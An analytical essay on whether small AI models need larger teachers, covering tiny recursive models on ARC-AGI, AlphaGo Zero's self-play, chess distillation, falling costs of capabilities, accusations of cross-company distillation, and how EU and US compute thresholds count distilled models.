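TRM's ARC-AGI scores depend on training on the test tasks themselves. This is legitimate because the training data include only the example pairs given to every solver for those tasks, not the answers. TRM receives a single grid and an identifier for the puzzle. Training has to link that identifier to the right rule, whereas a person or a language model would read a new puzzle's examples and infer the rule from them.

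ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, examined this approach in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The paper studied TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. HRM normally trained on examples from 960 tasks, including the 400 it would be tested on. When ARC Prize removed the other 560, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of HRM's ability came from the examples of the puzzles it was about to solve. On a hidden set of tasks, whose examples it had also trained on, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

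Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found the same dependence in a public copy of TRM. The copy scored 40% with the correct puzzle identifiers and 0% with wrong or blank ones. They suggest that each identifier retrieves a stored program for one puzzle, which the small network then carries out.

The usual figure of 7 million parameters for TRM excludes these identifiers. Every variant of every puzzle has its own list of 512 learned numbers, so 960 tasks with 1,000 variants each can add almost 500 million numbers. The network uses only one list at a time, so running it still takes little compute, but the lists may hold much of what TRM learns about individual puzzles.

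Roye-Azar and colleagues also measured how much the voting and the repetition add. A single attempt at each puzzle scored 29.25%, about 11 points less than a vote over 1,000 variants. Stopping after the first round of updates scored 38.25%, compared with 40.5% for all the rounds. ARC Prize had found something similar in HRM, where training with many rounds of refinement raised accuracy by more than 15 points when the model was run for only one round. On these puzzles, repeated computation helped more with learning the task than with carrying it out. This is Karpathy's distinction on a tiny scale, with repetition in place of model size.

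Later work has confirmed the scores. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) retrained TRM and got 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. McGovern then entered a pretrained copy in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, where it could train on the examples of unseen tasks for only 12,500 steps, and it scored 6.67%. An earlier trial that kept the network fixed and trained only the identifiers for new puzzles scored almost zero. Evidently, the network had not learned general skills that could be applied to a new puzzle just by training a new identifier.

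Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, raised the scores to 50.0% and 8.3% with a simpler design of the same size. They cite another small network that reached 53.8% and 16.0% with twice as many layers and twice as much training. They also found that TRM is fragile. Its accuracy on Sudoku peaked at 88.3% and fell to 77.3% by the end of training, while it kept improving on the training puzzles.

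CompressARC is an even purer case, because it was given neither a teacher nor a dataset. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 76,000 parameters, starts from random values for each puzzle, and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It looks for the shortest description of the examples, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule, and it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks.

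Small networks can therefore learn to solve some abstract puzzles without help from a larger model. They have not been the first to reach a given level of performance, and the best large models now score far higher. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The large models may have trained on a lot of ARC-like data, as ARC Prize (2025) suspected of earlier ones, but TRM trains on such data too.

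### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

The best counterexample to the strongest form of the claim is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program started from random play with only the rules of Go and became stronger than any previous player, human or machine.

Its network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is a probability p for each possible move, a guess at how promising the move is. The other is a number v between −1 and 1, a guess at who will win. The network's guesses alone would be poor at first, so the program improves on them by search. For each move in a game, it explores 1,600 lines of play. At each point along a line, it follows the move with the highest value of

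Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average of v over the positions that the move has led to so far, N is how many times the search has visited the current position, n is how many times it has tried this move there, and c is a constant. The search tends to choose a move if it has worked well (high Q), or if the network rates it highly and the search has barely tried it (high p, low n).

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search begins with A, finds that it loses a group of stones several moves later, and turns to B. By the end it has spent 80% of its visits on B. These shares of visits, called π, are a better guide to the position than the network's first guess was. The program usually plays B, carries on to the end of the game, and records the winner as z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

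(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

where the sum runs over all the moves. The first term teaches the network to predict the winner. The second teaches it to propose the moves that the search preferred, and is the same kind of loss that a student has when it learns from a teacher's probabilities. AlphaGo Zero thus distils from a teacher that consists of the same network plus search. After an update, the network suggests B straight away, so the next search starts from better guesses and sees further.

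The smaller of AlphaGo Zero's two versions played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The larger one played 29 million games in 40 days and won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest program until then, whose training had started from human games. The two versions' layer sizes imply about 23 million and 46 million parameters. This was small even for the time, since VGG-16, a well-known image classifier from 2014, had 138 million.

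AlphaGo Zero was small, had no larger teacher, and was the first system to play Go at its level, so discovering how to play Go that well did not require a large model. VibeThinker and TRM do not meet all three of these conditions.

Training AlphaGo Zero still took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. AlphaGo Zero had less than a thousandth as many parameters and used its computation for search. If a game lasts about 200 moves, 29 million games with 1,600 lines of play per move come to about 9 trillion evaluations by the network. Each evaluation takes about 33 billion operations because the network applies most of its parameters at each of the board's 361 points.

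The amount of computation could also be reduced. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (David Wu, 2019) described KataGo, a program that played about as well as a comparable project's while using about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo started with a very small network and moved to larger ones as it improved, so the larger networks learned from games that smaller ones had played. This is the reverse of Karpathy's staircase, in which the large model helps train the small one.

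### Who teaches whom in chess

In 2024, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind published *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading chess program, spend 50 milliseconds judging each legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion judgements, which would take a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these judgements. Without looking ahead, the network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

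The student was much larger than its teacher, Stockfish, whose network has tens of millions of parameters. Stockfish's strength comes from searching huge numbers of positions. The student needed a bigger network to play without search, and versions with 9 million and 136 million parameters played worse than the largest one. Even that version was about 400 rating points weaker than Stockfish searching for 50 milliseconds. This is the reverse of the usual claim, because a small network with search made the discoveries and a larger network was needed to use them without search.

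AlphaGo Zero's network also plays far worse without search. Its rating drops from 5,185 to 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. That is slightly below the first AlphaGo's rating when it beat the European champion in 2015. Even after training, part of the system's ability comes from the search, which has to run again for every move.

Stockfish's first neural network had no larger network to teach it, although Stockfish has also learned from a larger one. Until 2020, Stockfish judged positions by rules that people had written and tuned. Version 12 added a small network, with about 10 million parameters, that runs very fast on ordinary processors. Stockfish's developers trained it on the engine's own evaluations, which came from searching several moves ahead. Version 12 won at least ten times as many games as it lost against version 11.

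From 2021, Stockfish's developers also trained it on data from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess. Leela's networks are larger and need graphics processors, so a large model was now helping a small one, as Karpathy and Dean describe. Leela's well-judged positions were useful, but Stockfish had beaten Leela in several finals of the main computer chess championship before it was trained on them.

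### When there is no scoreboard

Self-play in Go and chess has two advantages that training in most other skills lacks. The rules determine the winner unambiguously and with almost no computation, and the opponent is always exactly the right strength. When a program plays itself, one side wins every decisive game, so even a beginner playing at random gets about as many wins as losses to learn from. VibeThinker's developers had to filter and weight their problems to stay near that balance.

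Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked, but a model has no matched opponent to train against. If a strong teacher already exists, using it is the easiest way to make up for that, which probably explains why nearly every small reasoning model has had one. No small language model discussed here has reached a new level of reasoning first and without help, so the strongest claim has been neither proved nor refuted for reasoning.

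A language model can also learn from its own search. SOAR has a model write programs to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, tests them on the example pairs, and trains the model on its attempts. It solved up to 52% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 without a collection of human solutions. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, SOAR starts with a model that has already learned to program from existing text.

That starting point matters for most practical skills. Chollet and colleagues argue that the AI methods of 2025 can reliably automate a task if the model's training text covers the necessary knowledge and the task provides feedback that a program can verify. Go requires no knowledge beyond its rules. A system for medicine or law can't generate facts about patients or statutes by playing against itself, so it has to store them or look them up.

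Search also helps large models. A program by the company Poetiq, which repeatedly has Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose solutions and check them, raised that model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. If small and large models both improve with search, a small model may need much more of it to reach a new capability first, and a company that wants to be first will probably combine a large model with search.

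For skills with no automatic check, such as writing a good essay or giving sound advice, someone has to judge each attempt. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero received 29 million verdicts, one per game. A person spending one minute on each would need 55 years without a break, so developers use substitutes for human judges. VibeThinker-3B's developers used the teachers' majority vote for problems without an answer key, and reward models, which are models trained to grade answers, for open-ended requests.

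Both substitutes, the vote and the reward model, can be wrong in ways that search makes worse. A vote removes errors that the teachers make at random, but if most of them share a misconception, it becomes the label. A reward model will sometimes score a bad answer above a good one, and a search through thousands of attempts is likely to find such answers. More search improves play in Go because the winner is always determined correctly, but with an imperfect judge it eventually produces answers that score higher and are no better.

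A large model may therefore be needed to judge these skills, even if a small one could do the searching. Judging is often easier than producing, so the judge might not have to be as capable as the system it trains. People can also judge when a few thousand verdicts are enough. Self-play's success in games doesn't show how good the judge has to be, because a game's rules determine the result without one.

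## The record of deployed systems: how fast capabilities get cheap, and who copies whom

Companies that sell AI models rarely publish experiments showing how much a teacher model contributed. Outsiders can still see when a level of performance first appears, how soon smaller models reach it and what it costs to run. These records are good evidence that a capability doesn't need a very large model for long, but weaker evidence of the cause, because several changes have made models cheaper at the same time.

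### Smaller models at the frontier

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI's largest models grew from 117 million parameters to an estimated 1.8 trillion. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the trend reversed. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, although both outperformed GPT-4 on benchmarks.

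Neither company publishes sizes, so Erdil estimated them from price and speed, since the same chips can run a smaller model faster and at lower cost. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output for GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which generated 100 to 150 tokens a second. After allowing for profit, Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, but warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are firmer evidence because their sizes are public. By December 2024, Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the original GPT-4 overall.

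Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, and gave 80% odds that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. When the budget for running a model is generous, a large model may do better than a small one, which can lose coherence in a long solution or miss complex patterns. If so, small models can handle tasks that were difficult a year or two ago, but the hardest current problems may still require large ones.

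### The delay before a capability runs at home

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, costs under $2,500 and can hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group's best scores over time and measured the average distance between the lines:

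| Measure | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (combines several tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people's choices between two answers) | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025.

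These data end in August 2025, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a later comparison. Epoch AI lists a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, released in February 2026, at 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.3, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. This single pair suggests a delay of about ten months, which is within the earlier range.

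The delay in everyday use is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, which may be why the delay on LM Arena is longest. In estimating memory, Epoch AI also assumes that the model handles only about 8,000 tokens at a time, while the answers of some reasoning models average 20,000. The published evaluations that supplied the scores may have used versions with more than 4 bits per parameter, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing parameters in 4 bits greatly reduced how many facts a model could hold. Part of the progress came from the hardware, since the previous card had room for only about 28 billion parameters.

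Between January and May 2026, the average delay for open-weight models of any size was four months. Epoch AI counted a model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the earlier record. If its estimated score had to be higher than the record, the delay was six months. These figures measure how fast other developers catch up, not how fast models shrink, because many of the models are very large, such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the delay is longer when measured from when a capability was first discovered than from when it was first released.

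### What a given score costs

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model (the article calls it o3, but the date fits the smaller o3-mini). Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question with GPT-5.6 Luna.

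The cost of a given level of performance falls unevenly. It drops at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors have it too. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

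A lower price doesn't have to come from a smaller model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Since anyone can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, competition should leave little profit in its price. They therefore took the difference between the fall in price for open-weight models and the faster fall for other models as a sign of shrinking profit margins. Next they removed the effect of cheaper computing, which another study had put at 30% a year, and attributed the rest to better algorithms. Their results for the models that offered the best scores for the price imply this breakdown, in which the factors multiply:

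| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Practice version of AIME |
|---|---|---|
| From smaller profit margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| From cheaper computing | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| From everything else | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The estimates are rough. For GPQA Diamond, the 90% confidence interval for "everything else" is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. But even the high end is well below 13-fold, so much of the price drop that Roodman and Bye report may have little to do with how developers train small models.

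Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Matching an old record, however, quickly becomes cheap. This contrast resembles Karpathy's distinction between discovering a capability and running it, although the rising cost comes from longer reasoning as well as larger models.

### Longer training or a teacher?

"Everything else" includes distillation, better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and longer training of small models. Longer training costs more once and reduces the cost of every answer, but it is not a better method. Erdil puts this trade-off first among the reasons models shrank after GPT-4, since demand had grown much faster than companies expected. Researchers had also revised their rule for dividing a training budget, and the new rule favoured smaller models and more text. Erdil thought that GPT-4o and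 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably learned from larger models as well, but this was an inference, as neither company had said so.

Google's Gemma 2 9B, released in June 2024, shows why the causes are hard to separate. It scores 119.5 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 121.8 for the version of GPT-4 from a year earlier, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. GPT-4 had perhaps 200 times as many parameters as Gemma's 9 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Google used 4.3 × 10^23 operations to train Gemma, which implies about 8 trillion tokens, or nearly 900 per parameter. The usual ratio is 20, about 45 times lower. But Google also trained Gemma on the next-token probabilities of a larger model. Either the extra text or the larger model's probabilities could account for most of the result.

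Google did test the teacher's effect at a smaller size. Its report on Gemma 2 compares two models with 2 billion parameters, both trained on 500 billion tokens. The model trained with a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for the model trained without one. This gain is much larger than Lu and Liu's best result, though the teacher and tests were different. The comparison also leaves out the computation used for the teacher, which could have been used to train the other model for longer.

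### Teachers inside one company

A company that owns both the teacher and the student can use the teacher's full probabilities and plan the two models together. Meta did this with Llama 4 in April 2025. It released Scout, with 109 billion parameters, and Maverick, with 400 billion, and said that both had learned from Behemoth, a model with almost 2 trillion. All three are mixture-of-experts models. Scout and Maverick each use 17 billion parameters per token and Behemoth uses 288 billion, so each student needs about a seventeenth of Behemoth's computation per token.

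Behemoth was still in training when Meta released its students. Meta saved computation by reusing the probabilities that Behemoth produced during its own training, so Maverick learned from an unfinished teacher. Panigrahi and colleagues found that partly trained teachers can be better for a student than finished ones, but Meta's stated reason was the saving in computation. Meta reported substantial improvements from the teacher but did not publish scores for a Maverick trained without it. The case therefore shows that a leading developer considered a very large teacher worth having, but it doesn't establish whether Maverick needed one.

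Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The smaller model sometimes overtakes the larger one. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes much of this to training Sonnet on the outputs of internal versions of Opus. If he is right, the public could see the smaller model's abilities before seeing those of the larger model used to train it.

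OpenAI's o3 models show how release dates can mislead. OpenAI presented results for the full o3 in December 2024, before it released o3-mini in January 2025, so it could have used the larger model to train the smaller one. But it didn't release the full o3 until April, so Epoch AI's table of GPQA Diamond scores shows o3-mini overtaking o1 in January with 77%, and o3 following in April with 83%.

### Accusations of copying between companies

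When the teacher belongs to a competitor, the student usually sees only its written answers. Most providers forbid customers to use these answers to build competing models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' reasoning traces when R1 came out, as Lambert recounts. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, against three Chinese companies that it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

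| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Purpose, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, as a reward model would. A stronger model can therefore help by judging answers that the student model finds itself. MiniMax appears to have wanted the newest model available. When Anthropic released a new one during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

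Three US government agencies (the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) made broader accusations in a September 2026 joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI developers. The agencies accuse six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew.

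The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development work. They say, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's output and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Claude Fable 5's output. They also say that Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its own models at software engineering and customer service. They object to DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million for V3, the model R1 was built on, because it leaves out the cost of the data taken from American models.

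Reuters found signs of a wider practice in more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its November report, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes how Chinese developers train their own models on the output of American ones in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for restrictions on buying chips.

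The order in which models appear is consistent with these accusations. Epoch AI reports that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, seven on average. Chinese developers would trail if they learned mainly from American models, but also if they worked independently with fewer chips.

### How strong is the case?

The dates raise doubts about the best-known example. The agencies name 12 models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's tables, at least eight of them came out after DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, released under the same names. But Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all after the period the agencies give.

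The list includes GPT-4o, which was available early enough. But GPT-4o was far worse than R1-Zero on the AIME, so copying its answers can't explain R1's skill at mathematics. The agencies say DeepSeek took capabilities in legal work, several kinds of writing, and agents' skills, but they don't list mathematics.

DeepSeek has denied the accusation about OpenAI's reasoning traces, telling the referees of its 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. The journal published the referees' reports. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B gives the denial some support, because that model improved at reasoning without such examples, but this shows only that R1 could have done the same.

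Lambert thinks that distillation from American models helps Chinese developers but is not crucial. He estimates that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model. But the number of exchanges alone is a poor guide to their effect, since Hu and colleagues needed only 920 of R1's solutions to make a model much better at mathematics. A better reason to expect little effect is that DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, so it had much less to gain from another model's reasoning than a developer without one would.

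MiniMax and Moonshot took far more. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, they collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of which went to MiniMax. Ai2 used 20 billion tokens of example answers to train Olmo 3. Lambert accepts that this much data could noticeably improve a model, and that a company without its own method for training a skill can gain a lot by copying quickly.

Lambert gives two reasons why the material might still not be decisive. First, training on another model's answers sometimes makes the student worse, so working out which answers to use and how to use them is a research problem. Second, the best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, where most of the computation goes into the student's own attempts, and a competitor's answers can't replace those attempts. The second reason is stronger, but the teacher still has an influence, since training on good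 examples beforehand makes the student's own attempts more productive.

A competitor's model output is cheap enough that a company might want it even if it could manage without it. At $15 per million tokens, the price Erdil gives for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost between $2 million and $6 million. The true price was probably lower, since part of each exchange is the customer's own text, which costs less. Lambert describes buying a model's output as a shortcut to more computing power, which is especially useful to companies that can't buy enough chips. The large model is needed here in the economic sense, but it belongs to a competitor rather than to the developer.

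Those making these judgements also have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. It argues that copying makes those limits look less effective than they are. The three agencies serve the government that imposes the limits. DeepSeek has a reputation for original research to protect. Lambert's own institute trains its models partly on other models' output, and he fears that a campaign against distillation would hurt open research. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American response as an effort to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests. These interests don't make the factual claims false. Anthropic's counts of exchanges come from its own records and are more reliable than its conclusion that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on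 American models.

American companies learn from competitors' models too. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert reports that when a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly." Lambert also says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models. LawAI quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. If almost everyone uses distillation, knowing that a developer used it doesn't help much in judging whether its model needed it.

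Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks independent Chinese labs copy because they lack good data. He argues that companies such as Alibaba should need to copy less because they can use data from their other businesses. The agencies later named Alibaba as well, but Xu had not ruled out copying by large companies.

### What would settle it

Even if every accusation is true, the accused companies might have been able to build their models independently. The accusations are mostly not about small models learning from large ones. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, while Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o, its alleged teacher, is 200 billion. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used also includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The companies wanted good training material, which did not always come from a larger model.

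The available evidence doesn't settle how Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.5, came close to GPT-5 with apparently far less computation. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh of the 6.6 × 10^25 it estimates, much more speculatively, for GPT-5. The agencies list GPT-5 among Moonshot's teacher models, so copying could explain the difference. Five months of progress in training methods could also explain part of it, as could tuning for public benchmarks, since Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do better on those than on private ones.

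The most direct test would use Moonshot's own records of which training samples came from other companies' models. Moonshot could remove those samples, train the model again with the same amount of computation, and see which abilities were missing. It could then add computation until those abilities returned or the budget ran out. Repeating all the training would be expensive, but Moonshot could start from the same base model and repeat only the later training, where most of these samples are used. The base model's training text would need checking too, since web pages now contain many answers written by AI.

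The dates on which companies lose access to a teacher model could help outsiders judge how much those companies depended on it. Anthropic knows when it closed the accounts and which skills each company was trying to copy. If MiniMax depended on Claude for agentic coding, its progress in that skill should have slowed after it lost access, compared with skills it had not tried to copy. If progress in both continued at the same pace, Claude had probably saved it only time or money. But the comparison works only if the company doesn't find another teacher, and MiniMax had switched to a new one in less than a day.

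## What compute rules count when a small model learns from a large one

The European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. A small model that learns from a large one may need very little training compute of its own, so these laws may cover it only if some of the large model's compute counts toward the small model's total.

### Why laws use training compute

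Legislators want to identify the most capable models early, ideally before training has finished. In 2024, the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave four reasons for using training compute to do this: it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can quantify it, they know the amount early, and outsiders can check it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) quotes these reasons with approval.

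Heim also co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study adds that compute rises with spending, so a threshold mainly affects developers with a lot of money. Benchmark scores measure abilities more directly, but they aren't available until the model exists, and a developer can deliberately make a model score badly.

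These arguments are weaker when a model's abilities come from another model's training. Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind point out that distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run it to produce what the student learns from, and to train the student. Most rules count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train.

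### What counts in Europe

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, extends the count to compute used for methods meant to improve the model before release, such as synthetic data generation.

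The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what a developer should include when checking a model against the threshold:

| Computation | Included? |
|---|---|
| Training the model, including any existing weights it started from | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
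| Training a teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Experiments that only taught the developers something | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The guidelines don't mention the compute a teacher uses to produce probabilities for a student. It presumably counts, because the general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, and the exception covers only the teacher's training. Erben and colleagues recommend the same treatment for a teacher whose parameters no longer change.

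Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about synthetic text, which they would leave out of the compute count. Developers can reuse it for other models, as they can human writing, and it is often impossible to tell which model wrote it. Counting it would also disadvantage a company that generates its own text over one that buys the same text. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the recital supports counting it, and the Commission followed the recital.

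Counting the computation used to generate training text rarely changes whether a model crosses a threshold. Microsoft's Phi-4 is an extreme case because so much of its training text was synthetic. Epoch AI estimates that generating that text took about 25% as much computation as Phi-4's first stage of training. A rough calculation gives a similar figure of about 19%. If GPT-4o uses 200 billion parameters, as Erdil estimated, writing 400 billion tokens takes 1.6 × 10^23 operations, while training 14 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^23. Together, these come to about a tenth of the EU threshold of 10^25. An extra 25% would take a model over the threshold only if it was already above 8 × 10^24.

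Another part of the guidelines complicates the exclusion of the teacher by treating everything a developer does to a model after its first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission also mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to tell one model from another. A law firm's blog post, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), concludes that a smaller variant is still a general-purpose model if the original was one. That conclusion makes sense for a student made by cutting down the teacher's own network. But a student with its own first stage of training seems to be a new model, and the guidelines explicitly apply the exclusion to new models.

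The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk whatever its training compute, including a very capable student model that falls below the threshold.

### What counts in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found that the order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward this threshold and did not address distillation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

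California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same number. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and explicitly counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes toward that total, but it doesn't mention teacher models.

New York legislators tried to cover student models. The 2025 bill for the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, or one produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model. It defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The act the governor signed in December 2025 covered distilled models only if their compute cost was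 above $5 million, according to a summary on JD Supra.

This clause would have left out many student models. It applied only to students smaller than their teachers. A model trained from a student was also exempt, because the teacher had to pass the 10^26 test itself. On-policy distillation might have been exempt too, since it resembles reinforcement learning more than supervised learning.

The clause is not in the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with a new article. A frontier model is now defined as a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained general-purpose one, that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The law firm Cooley also notes the removal in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and says legislators took the new definition almost word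 for word from California.

The compute total in the amended act includes the original training run and any "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that fine-tunes an existing model therefore apparently must count the compute used to train that model, but a company that trains a new network on the model's answers need not. The Commission's guidelines make the same distinction, although either method can pass on the same skill.

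### Five ways to count DeepSeek's smallest student

DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 shows how much depends on what is included. The calculation uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token for training and two for writing text. It also relies on these assumptions:

- The student has 1.54 billion parameters, and its base model trained on 18 trillion tokens. An unnamed model in the Commission's guidelines has exactly these figures. Any extra training on mathematics would add about 9 × 10^21 operations per trillion tokens.
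- DeepSeek trained the student three times on 800,000 samples that averaged 5,400 tokens.
- A model that uses 37 billion parameters per token wrote all the samples, and DeepSeek discarded nine for every one it kept.
- The teacher's base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and its reinforcement learning took a fifth as much computation again, which is Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero.

| What the count adds | Operations | Running total |
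|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Training the student's base model | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Generating the samples | 3.2 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
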